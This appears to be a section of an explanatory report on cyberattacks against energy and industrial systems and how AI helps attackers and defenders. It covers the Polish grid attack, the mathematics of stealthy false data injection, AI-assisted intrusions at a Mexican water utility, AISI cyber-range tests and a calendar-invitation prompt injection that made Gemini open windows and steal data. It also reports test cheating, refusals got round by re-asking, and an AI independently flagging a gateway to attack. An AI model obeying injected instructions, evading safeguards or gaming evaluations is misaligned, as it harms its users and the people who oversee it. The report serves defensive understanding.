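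It is uncertain whether a successful wiper would have cut the heat. The security company ESET, whose product blocked the wiper, found nothing in it aimed at industrial equipment, and a boiler can often run for a while without the office computers. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's report, which says the half-million were heat customers and that losing the wind and solar farms would not have endangered the grid. One Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, but the prime minister said the system had never been at risk.

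The attackers used a different wiper at the manufacturing company, which seems to have been a target of opportunity. CERT Polska thinks a large language model wrote much of the wiper's code. The code contained nonsensical comments, and it overwrote only part of each file, presumably to save time, but in a way that was slower than overwriting the whole file.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, caused more physical disruption. Its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down at around 7 a.m. Contractors were working on the site, so the company assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes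 a route the team had never seen in a real attack.

The attackers reached the heating plant through a wind farm. The farm's substation had a mobile router that connected the RTU to the grid operator over a private mobile network. The grid operator required all its communication with the RTU to pass through a serial cable, which limits what an intruder can send, and the wind farm complied. But no requirement covered the router's administration page, which was accessible from the farm's network. The attackers logged in to the router and searched the private network for other devices. They found a PLC at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to reach the plant's control network.

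This worked because the private network allowed any connected device to contact any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises plants that cannot check how a private mobile network works to trust it no more than the internet. It also advises network operators to stop connected devices from contacting each other.

The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December they stopped its Siemens controllers and locked them with a password, much as other attackers did at the Minnesota waterworks seven months later. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

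### Which Russian agency

Investigators agreed early that the attackers were Russian but disagreed about which agency they worked for. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) notes that analysts link this group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The group was known for spying, and nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to it before.

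ESET instead attributed the wiper to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence (the GRU) that caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The wiper resembled one ESET had found in Ukraine, and both were distributed in a similar way. ESET had only medium confidence in this conclusion, partly because Sandworm had usually tried to disguise its operations in Poland. Dragos, with moderate confidence, also attributed the attack to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska considered the similarities in the code too general to identify the attackers.

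ESET and CERT Polska could both be right. ESET did not see how the attackers got in and suggests that another group may have gained access first and handed it over, as ESET had seen happen in Ukraine. However, CERT Polska found that the overlap with Static Tundra extends to the connections used to deploy the wiper, which makes a complete handover less likely.

On 13 July 2026, the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Center 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* mentions sabotage of combined heat and power plants. Neither statement includes technical evidence, though the governments may have intelligence they cannot publish. A month earlier, ESET was still naming Sandworm, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. Center 16 seems the likelier culprit, but the answer would matter little to a wind farm owner, because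 either group could have spent years developing special tools, yet the attackers got into most of the equipment with default passwords.

### When false readings look normal

The Polish attack was easy to notice because the grid operator lost contact with the sites. The attackers controlled the devices that report measurements to the operator, so they could probably have left those devices running and falsified the measurements, which would have been harder to notice.

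The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm, discovered by security researchers in 2010, that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It altered how the centrifuges ran while playing recorded normal readings back to the monitoring system, so the plant appeared healthy to staff. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, cite Stuxnet as evidence that attacks of this general kind are feasible against power systems.

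A grid operator has some protection against false readings because it has more meters than it strictly needs. If one meter shows a large flow into a junction and the others show a small flow out of it, at least one meter must be wrong. Control centres use a calculation called state estimation to combine the readings into one picture of the grid and find any that don't fit.

In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that

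z = Hx + e

Here x is the state of the grid, a list of quantities the operator wants to know, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. The list z contains the meter readings, and e contains their small errors. The matrix H gives the reading each meter should show for any state, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

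The computer calculates the state that best fits the readings, written x̂. It then subtracts the readings expected for that state, Hx̂, from the actual readings, z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its size exceeds a chosen threshold, the computer raises an alarm.

Suppose the operator wants to know only the power flowing along one line, and its true value is 10. Two meters measure it directly. A third is at a point where two identical lines meet, so it reads twice as much. Then H = (1, 1, 2), and perfect meters would read (10, 10, 20). If all three meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is the first reading plus the second plus twice the third, all divided by six.

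| What happens | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings are honest | (10, 10, 20) | 10 | 0 |
| An attacker changes one meter | (13, 10, 20) | 10.5 | about 2.7 |
| An attacker changes all three consistently | (13, 13, 26) | 13 | 0 |
| The first meter is secure, and the attacker changes the other two | (10, 13, 26) | 12.5 | about 2.7 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter's reading, to 13, the estimate moves to 10.5. The meters should then read (10.5, 10.5, 21), so the residual is (2.5, −0.5, −1). Its size, the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 2.7, which would trigger an alarm set at 1. If the attacker instead changes all three readings to what they would be if the flow really were 13, no alarm goes off and the operator accepts the false estimate.

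Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this works on a grid of any size, as long as the simple equation above holds. The attacker picks an error c to add to the state and changes the readings by a = Hc. In the example, c is 3 and a is (3, 3, 6). The estimate comes from the formula

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. Putting Hc into this formula in place of z gives exactly c, so the false readings move the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

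(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The attack therefore adds nothing to the ordinary disagreement between meters. If honest meters had read (10.1, 9.9, 20), the residual would have been about 0.14, and it would still be 0.14 after the attacker added (3, 3, 6).

Stuxnet's method of replaying recorded readings would also pass the test. Readings recorded at the same moment were all true then, so they still agree with each other when an attacker replays them. The attacker doesn't need to know H, but does need to replace every reading that would otherwise reveal the present state, which on a grid could mean readings from hundreds of meters.

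The software works correctly throughout. If the line in the example could safely carry only 12, a controller acting on the false estimate would reduce the flow to correct an overload that didn't exist. False readings of (7, 7, 14) could hide a real overload. Other controllers that act on measurements have the same weakness. An insulin pump could receive false glucose readings, for example, or an aircraft could receive false satellite positions.

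### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker doesn't need to know the grid's true state, because the same change works whatever the unaltered readings are. But the attacker does need to know the matrix H. In a longer journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that H is normally available only in the control centre. It also changes often, because companies take lines out of service for maintenance and equipment fails.

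The attacker must also be able to change every reading that the false state would affect, which in the example means all three. On a real grid, each junction affects only nearby meters, which makes the attack easier. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions, changing 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable. An attacker who doesn't care which errors to cause has more options. If a grid has m readings and n unknown quantities, the operator has m − n independent checks, and an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find false readings that satisfy all of them.

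These results come from a simplified model. Under the more complicated equations that describe a real grid, the necessary change also depends on the grid's current state, so the attacker needs a good estimate of that too. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack designed with the simple model set off the alarm of an estimator that uses the full equations, unless the attacker knew at least half of the grid's layout. In another test, attackers with partial knowledge were easier to catch than attackers with none, because they changed many readings in ways that didn't match. But an attacker with full knowledge moved one voltage angle by four degrees without changing the residual.

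Falsifying grid measurements is an attack suited to a patient state. A hacktivist who finds an exposed screen has no use for the grid's measurement matrix, H, and no easy way to get it. The attackers in Poland, by contrast, used stolen credentials to download emails and files about control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks. There is no sign that they planned to falsify measurements, but an attacker with that aim would look for much the same documents.

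Liu and colleagues also mention that an experienced operator might notice something odd, a defence that doesn't depend on mathematics. In 2011 people usually took part in decisions based on the estimate. An AI that adjusted generators automatically would remove that check unless its designers replaced it, for example with independent limits on the equipment.

### Which meters to protect

An operator can block the attack without securing every meter. Suppose the attacker in the example cannot change the first meter, which still reads 10. Changing the other two readings to 13 and 26 then produces a residual of about 2.7, which triggers an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would need a false state that leaves the first reading unchanged, and none exists in this example.

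The same reasoning applies to larger grids. The protected meters' readings must be enough to determine the whole state. This requires their rows of H to have full column rank, which means that no nonzero error c leaves all their readings unchanged. A grid with n unknown quantities therefore needs at least n protected meters, placed so that their rows meet this condition. The standard 118-junction test grid that Hoque and colleagues used has 700 measurements and 235 unknowns, so an operator would have to secure at least about a third of the measurements. This is expensive, but an operator could start with the parts of the grid where a false estimate would do the most harm.

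Protecting meters also requires changing how the software responds to an alarm. A common method is to discard the reading that fits worst and calculate again. In the example with one secure meter, that reading is the correct one. Once it is discarded, the remaining readings, 13 and 26, agree perfectly, and the estimate becomes 13. The software must therefore be set up to keep readings from protected meters. Those readings must also reach the control centre by a route that the attacker cannot alter, or protecting the meter is pointless.

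### Detectors that learn from data

Many researchers have tried to catch false measurements with machine learning. Their detectors learn from past data what normal readings look like and raise an alarm when new readings differ too much. Xiao and Weng show why this often fails. Many of these detectors are in effect versions of the residual test, since they measure how far a set of readings is from those that the physics of the grid allows. They therefore miss false readings that obey the physics, regardless of how they learned what it allows.

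Xiao and Weng also show that attackers may not need the exact H, because they can learn the pattern from historical measurements, which utilities increasingly share with outside companies for analysis. The secrecy of H is therefore less reassuring. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), an AI that generates false readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84 percent of the time on average. Detection in the other 16 percent of cases could still expose an attacker who has to keep up the deception for hours.

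Published accuracy figures for detectors can also be too high. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on half-second samples of network traffic and electrical measurements. When they shuffled the samples at random, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so shuffling lets the detector train on near-copies of the test samples. When the researchers trained it only on earlier data and tested it on later data, its score fell to 0.88 on average and 0.77 in the worst case. Even these scores may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording and the detector may have learned to recognise the recordings rather than the attacks.

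The attacks a detector can catch depend heavily on the data it receives. One detector, tested on real traffic from a protocol that substations use, examined only the outside of each message, such as its type, timing and sender. It caught 98 percent of the attacks that blocked reports but only 11 percent of those that changed a value, because the value is inside the message. It also produced about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, enough that staff might start ignoring them.

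Adding physical measurements helped a detector catch inconsistent false values. On a simulated grid, the detector with both kinds of data caught nearly all of them. It flagged only 6 percent of the false data that followed a = Hc, about the same rate as for normal data, so it did no better than chance at detecting that kind of false data.

Two other tests did better because they don't rely on disagreement between meters. One predicts the next state of the grid from recent ones and raises an alarm if the estimated state departs from the prediction. This catches sudden changes, but an attacker can evade it by changing the false measurements gradually. When the false angle grew by 0.02 degrees per step, the test caught 10 percent of the attacks on a simulated grid with 14 junctions.

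Demand rises and falls in familiar patterns, and the voltage angles follow, so a grid uses only some of the states that physics allows. The other test learns these patterns and measures how far the current estimate is from them, so an attacker gains much less by moving slowly. On the small grid, it caught every attack at every speed. On the grid with 118 junctions, it caught all the attacks at 0.05 degrees per step or faster but only 48 percent of the slowest ones. An attacker might also evade it by falsifying many parts of the grid together to imitate a normal pattern, though this leaves less freedom to choose the error. All of these tests used simulated demand, and real demand may be less regular.

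A slow attack at least gives defenders more time to find the intruder. They may need that time, because the first signs of intruders at the larger Polish plant appeared about nine months before the wiper.

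## A hobbyist, a Mexican water utility and attackers who use AI

Intruders explored the larger Polish heat and power plant for months before they tried to wipe its computers. AI models can now do part of such work for people who lack the time or training. In early 2026, a model helped a man accidentally gain access to connected devices in thousands of homes.

### Seven thousand robot vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, to work out how DJI's phone app communicates with the company's servers, and then built his own app to do the same. When he connected it, he had an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026). He could look through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor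 plans of strangers' homes. TechSpot reports that he could also drive the vacuums, and that the total was more than 10,000 devices including DJI's other connected products. Some of these were large batteries for home backup power.

The vacuums use MQTT, a common standard for messages between connected devices. Each device sends its messages to a central server, called a broker, and labels them with a topic. An app receives a device's messages by subscribing to its topic. It can subscribe to many topics at once with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name.

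To connect to DJI's broker, an app had to present a registered customer's digital key. The broker accepted Azdoufal's key because it was genuine, extracted from his own vacuum. The broker should then have checked which devices he was entitled to reach. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI had set up no such check, so a wildcard subscription brought in messages from every device on the network. Azdoufal's app collected more than 100,000 of them in nine minutes.

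Security engineers distinguish authentication, which checks who is connecting, from authorisation, which checks what they may access. DJI's broker authenticated users but then gave them access to every device's messages. DJI replied that it had always encrypted the messages, but that encryption only keeps out eavesdroppers between the device and the server. The broker decrypted the messages and sent them to Azdoufal. The broker's code may have been correct, because a broker enforces only the access rules that its operator gives it.

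The AI saved Azdoufal the tedious work of decoding the app's messages, which an experienced engineer could have done without it. It didn't create the security hole or break through any defence. Azdoufal wasn't a novice, as he ran AI projects at a property management company. But few people would spend weeks decoding a vacuum cleaner's messages just to use a game controller with it. AI made the work easy enough to do for fun, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

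DJI says it found the problem itself in late January. It repaired its servers on 8 and 10 February, although a spokesperson had already told The Verge that the fix was in place while thousands of vacuums were still responding. Central servers exposed every customer to a single mistake, but they also let DJI correct it for everyone within days without owners having to install anything, which nobody could do for the French freezers.

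### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine those related to the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

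The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and summarise it in Spanish. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, AI directed about 75 percent of the commands that the attacker ran on victims' computers. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next. All of it relied on techniques that anyone can look up. The speed of the work impressed Dragos. When a tool failed, Claude rewrote it immediately, and a basic program for controlling hijacked computers became a professional one within two days.

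In January the attacker, who was already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to map it. The attacker was looking for data to steal, and nothing suggests that they had considered the utility's machinery. Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff control the equipment through a web page. Although nobody had told it to look for such a system, Claude identified the server as a likely route to the machinery and rated it a valuable target.

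The web page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, listed default passwords and others based on information about the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further. A human seems to have decided to go ahead with the attempt. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the attacker, after learning of the gateway, told the model to attack it.

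Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, concludes that passwords, firewalls and patches will be less and less sufficient on their own, and that plants also need such monitoring. In Monterrey a decent password was enough, but it was the only barrier on that page. If the page had also required a second proof of identity, guessing the password would not have let an attacker in. The case also gives some support to the company's advice, because a long run of failed logins is one of the easier signs of an attack to detect.

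### Tests on simulated networks

Investigators see only the intrusions that someone discovers, and they can seldom tell from the files how much a human helped the AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network, with about 20 computers in four segments. The model starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The work includes exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between computers and taking programs apart to see how they work (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. A second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, but they lead through ordinary computers to an industrial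 control system.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, but this was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers and the test didn't measure what it could do with the controllers.

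In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, two versions of the model shared that name, and the later one was much stronger. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who can pay for more runs may need only one to succeed.

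Neither range had anyone defending it. The model could set off any number of alarms without consequence, so the results show that it can find a series of weaknesses and use each to reach the next, but not that it could do so unnoticed. This limitation matters more for a bank with analysts on duty all night than for a waterworks with three employees and nobody watching its network, which is much more like these ranges.

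AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while models were still making progress. That limit makes the scores too low. But AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and a model that takes a shortcut available only in the test will score too high.

### A network without a planted way in

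AISI had planted weaknesses in both of those ranges for the model to find, but it planted none in its next test, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the test with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research company's office network, not a power plant. The network has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that blocks known kinds of attack.

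AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two already had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

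Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats to the models' success. A badly configured router gave the models access to protected services that they should have had to work to reach. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also ran without the public versions' safeguards, and again no person or AI responded to the attack.

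Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

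The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products instead of a simulated company. It gave the model off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and set objectives an attacker might have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over an earlier model on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". Some products are evidently still too hard for these models, though a lone attacker can usually choose an easier one.

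### What a lone attacker can get

Astra has safeguards against members of the public using it to break into companies. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeds, but an intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to suspicious ones. These measures make an attack slower and riskier for the attacker, but in the Monterrey case a year earlier, one person or group got a lot of help from ordinary commercial models.

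Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor users or cut them off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Their safeguards did little to stop the testers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times and it complied.

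These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither can fully replace a skilled hacker, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI also warns that the past gap between open and closed models can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large improvements of 2026. The NCSC expects that they will, and that models about as capable as Astra will be available to download during 2027.

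Lone attackers have the most to gain from AI because it gives them skills they never had, at a price most people can afford. States already employ people who can do what these models do, so AI mainly saves them time.

### Knowing which valve to open

Sabotaging machinery requires knowing how it works as well as breaking into a network. Help Net Security argues that physical attacks have stayed rare because few attackers know enough to do damage. Its article draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

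Its best example is the Israeli food plant that Cyber Isnaad Front, the Iranian front group, attacked before it attacked the French freezers. The plant's refrigeration system circulated carbon dioxide, partly as a liquid and partly as a gas. Its compressors could handle only the gas, because liquid hardly compresses and can wreck them. The intruders set certain valves to manual control and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but the intruders needed knowledge of refrigeration to choose the right valves.

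The article uses ZionSiphon, a program written to sabotage Israeli water treatment plants, as a contrasting case. ZionSiphon was meant to raise the chlorine level, flow and pressure, but it deleted itself first because of a mistake in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target. Even without that mistake it would have failed, because the part that should have changed the settings only added text to a file. Its developers knew what they wanted to change, and a faulty check is an ordinary programming mistake, which AI is good at finding. So although the article presents the failure as a lack of engineering knowledge, the case suggests that attackers have sometimes lacked programming skill as well, and that shortage is easing faster.

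Other cases show that attackers can do a lot of damage with very little engineering knowledge. The lockouts in Minnesota required no knowledge of pumps, and in Poland the attackers disabled substation equipment by corrupting its software. The French attack required somewhat more knowledge, but any refrigeration technician knows that defrosting warms a freezer. A lack of expertise hinders attackers who want to destroy heavy machinery much more than those who want to cause disruption.

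Sabotage may also be rare because few attackers have a motive for it. A thief earns nothing from a broken compressor, and a state that could destroy one may be saving the ability for a war. In autumn 2025 the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to change something came from one machine. Many of the people who look at these devices apparently don't try to change them, although some may be preparing to.

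AI could make engineering knowledge less scarce, but the Monterrey case is only modest evidence that it already has. Claude recognised a gateway and explained why it mattered, which requires much less knowledge than identifying which valve will destroy a compressor. Dragos says current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. However, general knowledge of refrigeration is in textbooks, and a model can explain it to anyone. An attacker usually still has to get the details of a particular plant from the plant itself, such as which controller output opens which valve, because no textbook contains them.

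### Scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned of attackers who seemed to be collecting this kind of information. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers found controllers on the internet with a search service like Censys's, and looked for outdated software and missing or default passwords. Their scripts could read and alter a controller's memory and its control program while looking like ordinary monitoring software. Some of the targeted models run safety functions.

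The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. But the scripts mostly replace knowledge of how to communicate with a Siemens controller, and a free software library already handled much of that. The same script would communicate equally well with a controller in a bakery or a chemical plant, but it wouldn't show an attacker what would cause harm in either. The scripts are therefore weak evidence that specialist knowledge no longer protects industrial plants.

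The attackers still had to learn about each plant. The agencies believe they were reading data from the controllers to understand their targets and prepare for later disruption. This fits the argument that attackers mainly lack knowledge of the machinery. Language models might help them get it. Earlier in the year, attackers copied control programs from American controllers, and language models are good at explaining unfamiliar programs. There is no public evidence that anyone has used a model on stolen control programs, but interpreting them seems a smaller advance than many that models made in 2026.

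In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers once had to buy devices or study technical manuals before they could attack the devices. Experts Sabin interviewed agreed that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need but doesn't change how they get in. The article also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached are unknown, so the case cannot show whether they succeeded because of AI or engineering knowledge.

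Taking the controllers off the internet would stop most lone attackers here too, whether a person or an AI wrote their scripts. It is less reliable against an attacker already in the office network, as in Monterrey, and AI models are getting much better at moving through such networks. The agencies therefore also advise owners to watch for connections at odd hours or from computers that engineers don't use.

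### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can search their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, for flaws before a product goes on sale. AI can also help write mathematical proofs that rule out certain mistakes. Once a defender repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it, however good the attacker's model is.

British government staff used AI at a series of government events to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, all since repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* puts the number found and fixed in two pilot schemes at more than 1,000. A central monitoring service also helped cut the time the government takes to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, though the minister who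 announced this did not credit AI for the improvement.

AI can also watch for intruders. The NCSC wants some AI agents to search networks for weaknesses while others defend them in real time. *BlueSTAR*, a 2026 research project, tests an AI defender on two simulated networks, one with a power distribution system and one with a water tank run by a Siemens controller. The defender gets readings from the industrial process but has to infer from indirect signs how far an attacker has got through the office computers. A plant operator would have the same difficulty, so this test is more realistic than one that shows the defender everything.

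The main objection is that finding a flaw doesn't repair the device. Once a manufacturer publishes a security update, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview can write working attacks on these flaws by itself, so Anthropic urges everyone to install updates much sooner. The NCSC now recommends installing them within hours rather than days. That is feasible for a web company, but much less so for the owners of controllers like those in the French shops and American waterworks. A model that finds another hundred flaws mostly adds to the list of flaws these owners cannot fix.

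AI is therefore likely to help defenders more than attackers where one company controls the software and can change it everywhere at once, as DJI did. Attackers are likely to benefit more where thousands of owners each look after an old device, which is the case for many of the machines that an AI might control. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect equipment that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, which helps whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first.

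Automated defence is also risky in such places. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports AI defenders but warns that in industrial and medical systems the wrong response can be as disruptive as the attack. An AI that wrongly disconnects a cooling pump's controller may cause the very disruption the attacker wanted, whereas wrongly disconnecting an office laptop would only interrupt someone's work for an afternoon.

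## The calendar invitation that operated a smart home

AI models can help attackers break into networks, but a model that operates devices can also give attackers a way in. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made Google's Gemini assistant open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment by hiding instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. An AI controlled these devices, unlike the equipment in the French shops and the Polish power plants. The technique, called indirect prompt injection, did not require the three Israeli researchers to steal a password or exploit an ordinary programming mistake. They attacked only their own accounts.

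### How the attack worked

Gemini can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone, and operate lights, heating and other equipment through Google Home. A central language model, called the orchestrator, routes each request to a specialised agent, such as the one for the calendar or the one for the home.

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. They send a meeting invitation with the instructions in its title. Depending on its settings, the victim's calendar adds events from everyone or only from known senders. The researchers think most people keep the default setting. The stricter setting would not stop an attacker the victim knows, such as a colleague or a former partner.

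Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent fetches them and passes their titles to the orchestrator. The attacker has worded the malicious title so that, partway through it, the list of events seems to end and a new instruction from the user seems to begin. The instruction is to open the windows once the user says something like "thanks". Gemini reads out the events, the victim thanks it, and the windows open.

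The delay let the attack bypass one of Google's precautions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not start the home agent directly. But the orchestrator kept the calendar agent's output in the conversation. When the user said "thanks", the orchestrator started the home agent, which the design allowed because it was responding to a message from the user.

### Fourteen attacks and how the researchers rated them

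The paper describes 14 attacks in five classes.

| Class | How it works | Attacks, with the risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The hidden text affects one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant saves the hidden text and uses it in later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text does the damage | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
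| Automatic agent invocation | Text read by one agent sets off another | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

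The researchers did not carry out all 14 attacks. They inferred that phishing would work because spam had, relied on someone else's earlier demonstration of disinformation, and described the worm without building it.

The researchers adapted their rating method from a security standard for cars. The impact of an attack is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. An attacker who wants to open the windows needs only a laptop (3), can strike at any time (3) and can prepare in less than a day (3). The attack also requires a computing graduate's skills (2), the victim's email address (2) and a routine action by the victim (2). The average is 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". Almost all the attacks share these scores, so the final ratings differ mainly because of impact.

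The paper concludes that 73 percent of the threats carry a high to critical risk. In its list, 10 of the 14 threats do, or 71 percent. The researchers may have counted video streaming twice, because they tried it with both an invitation and an email. That would make the count 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

In either case, the percentage is less informative than the demonstrations because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose to list. Their method rates an attack "very likely" if it is easy to attempt, whether or not anyone has seen it in real use, and the paper does not report how often attempts failed. Some of the scores are also debatable. The researchers rated the privacy risk of opening a window (someone could photograph the resident through it) as critical, but the safety risk (a burglar could climb in) as only severe.

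### Google's fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement that June, Google described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had sent it videos of them. It had nevertheless made several changes. Gemini now asked for the user's approval before risky operations, including controlling devices. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, looked for malicious instructions, and another check removed suspicious links. Google said it had tested these changes against the original attacks and many variations.

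Nassi and colleagues estimated that good protections would reduce all 14 risks to medium or lower. They assumed that an attacker facing those protections would need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised computers and several months. They did not repeat the attacks to test the estimate, and the protections they assessed differed partly from Google's.

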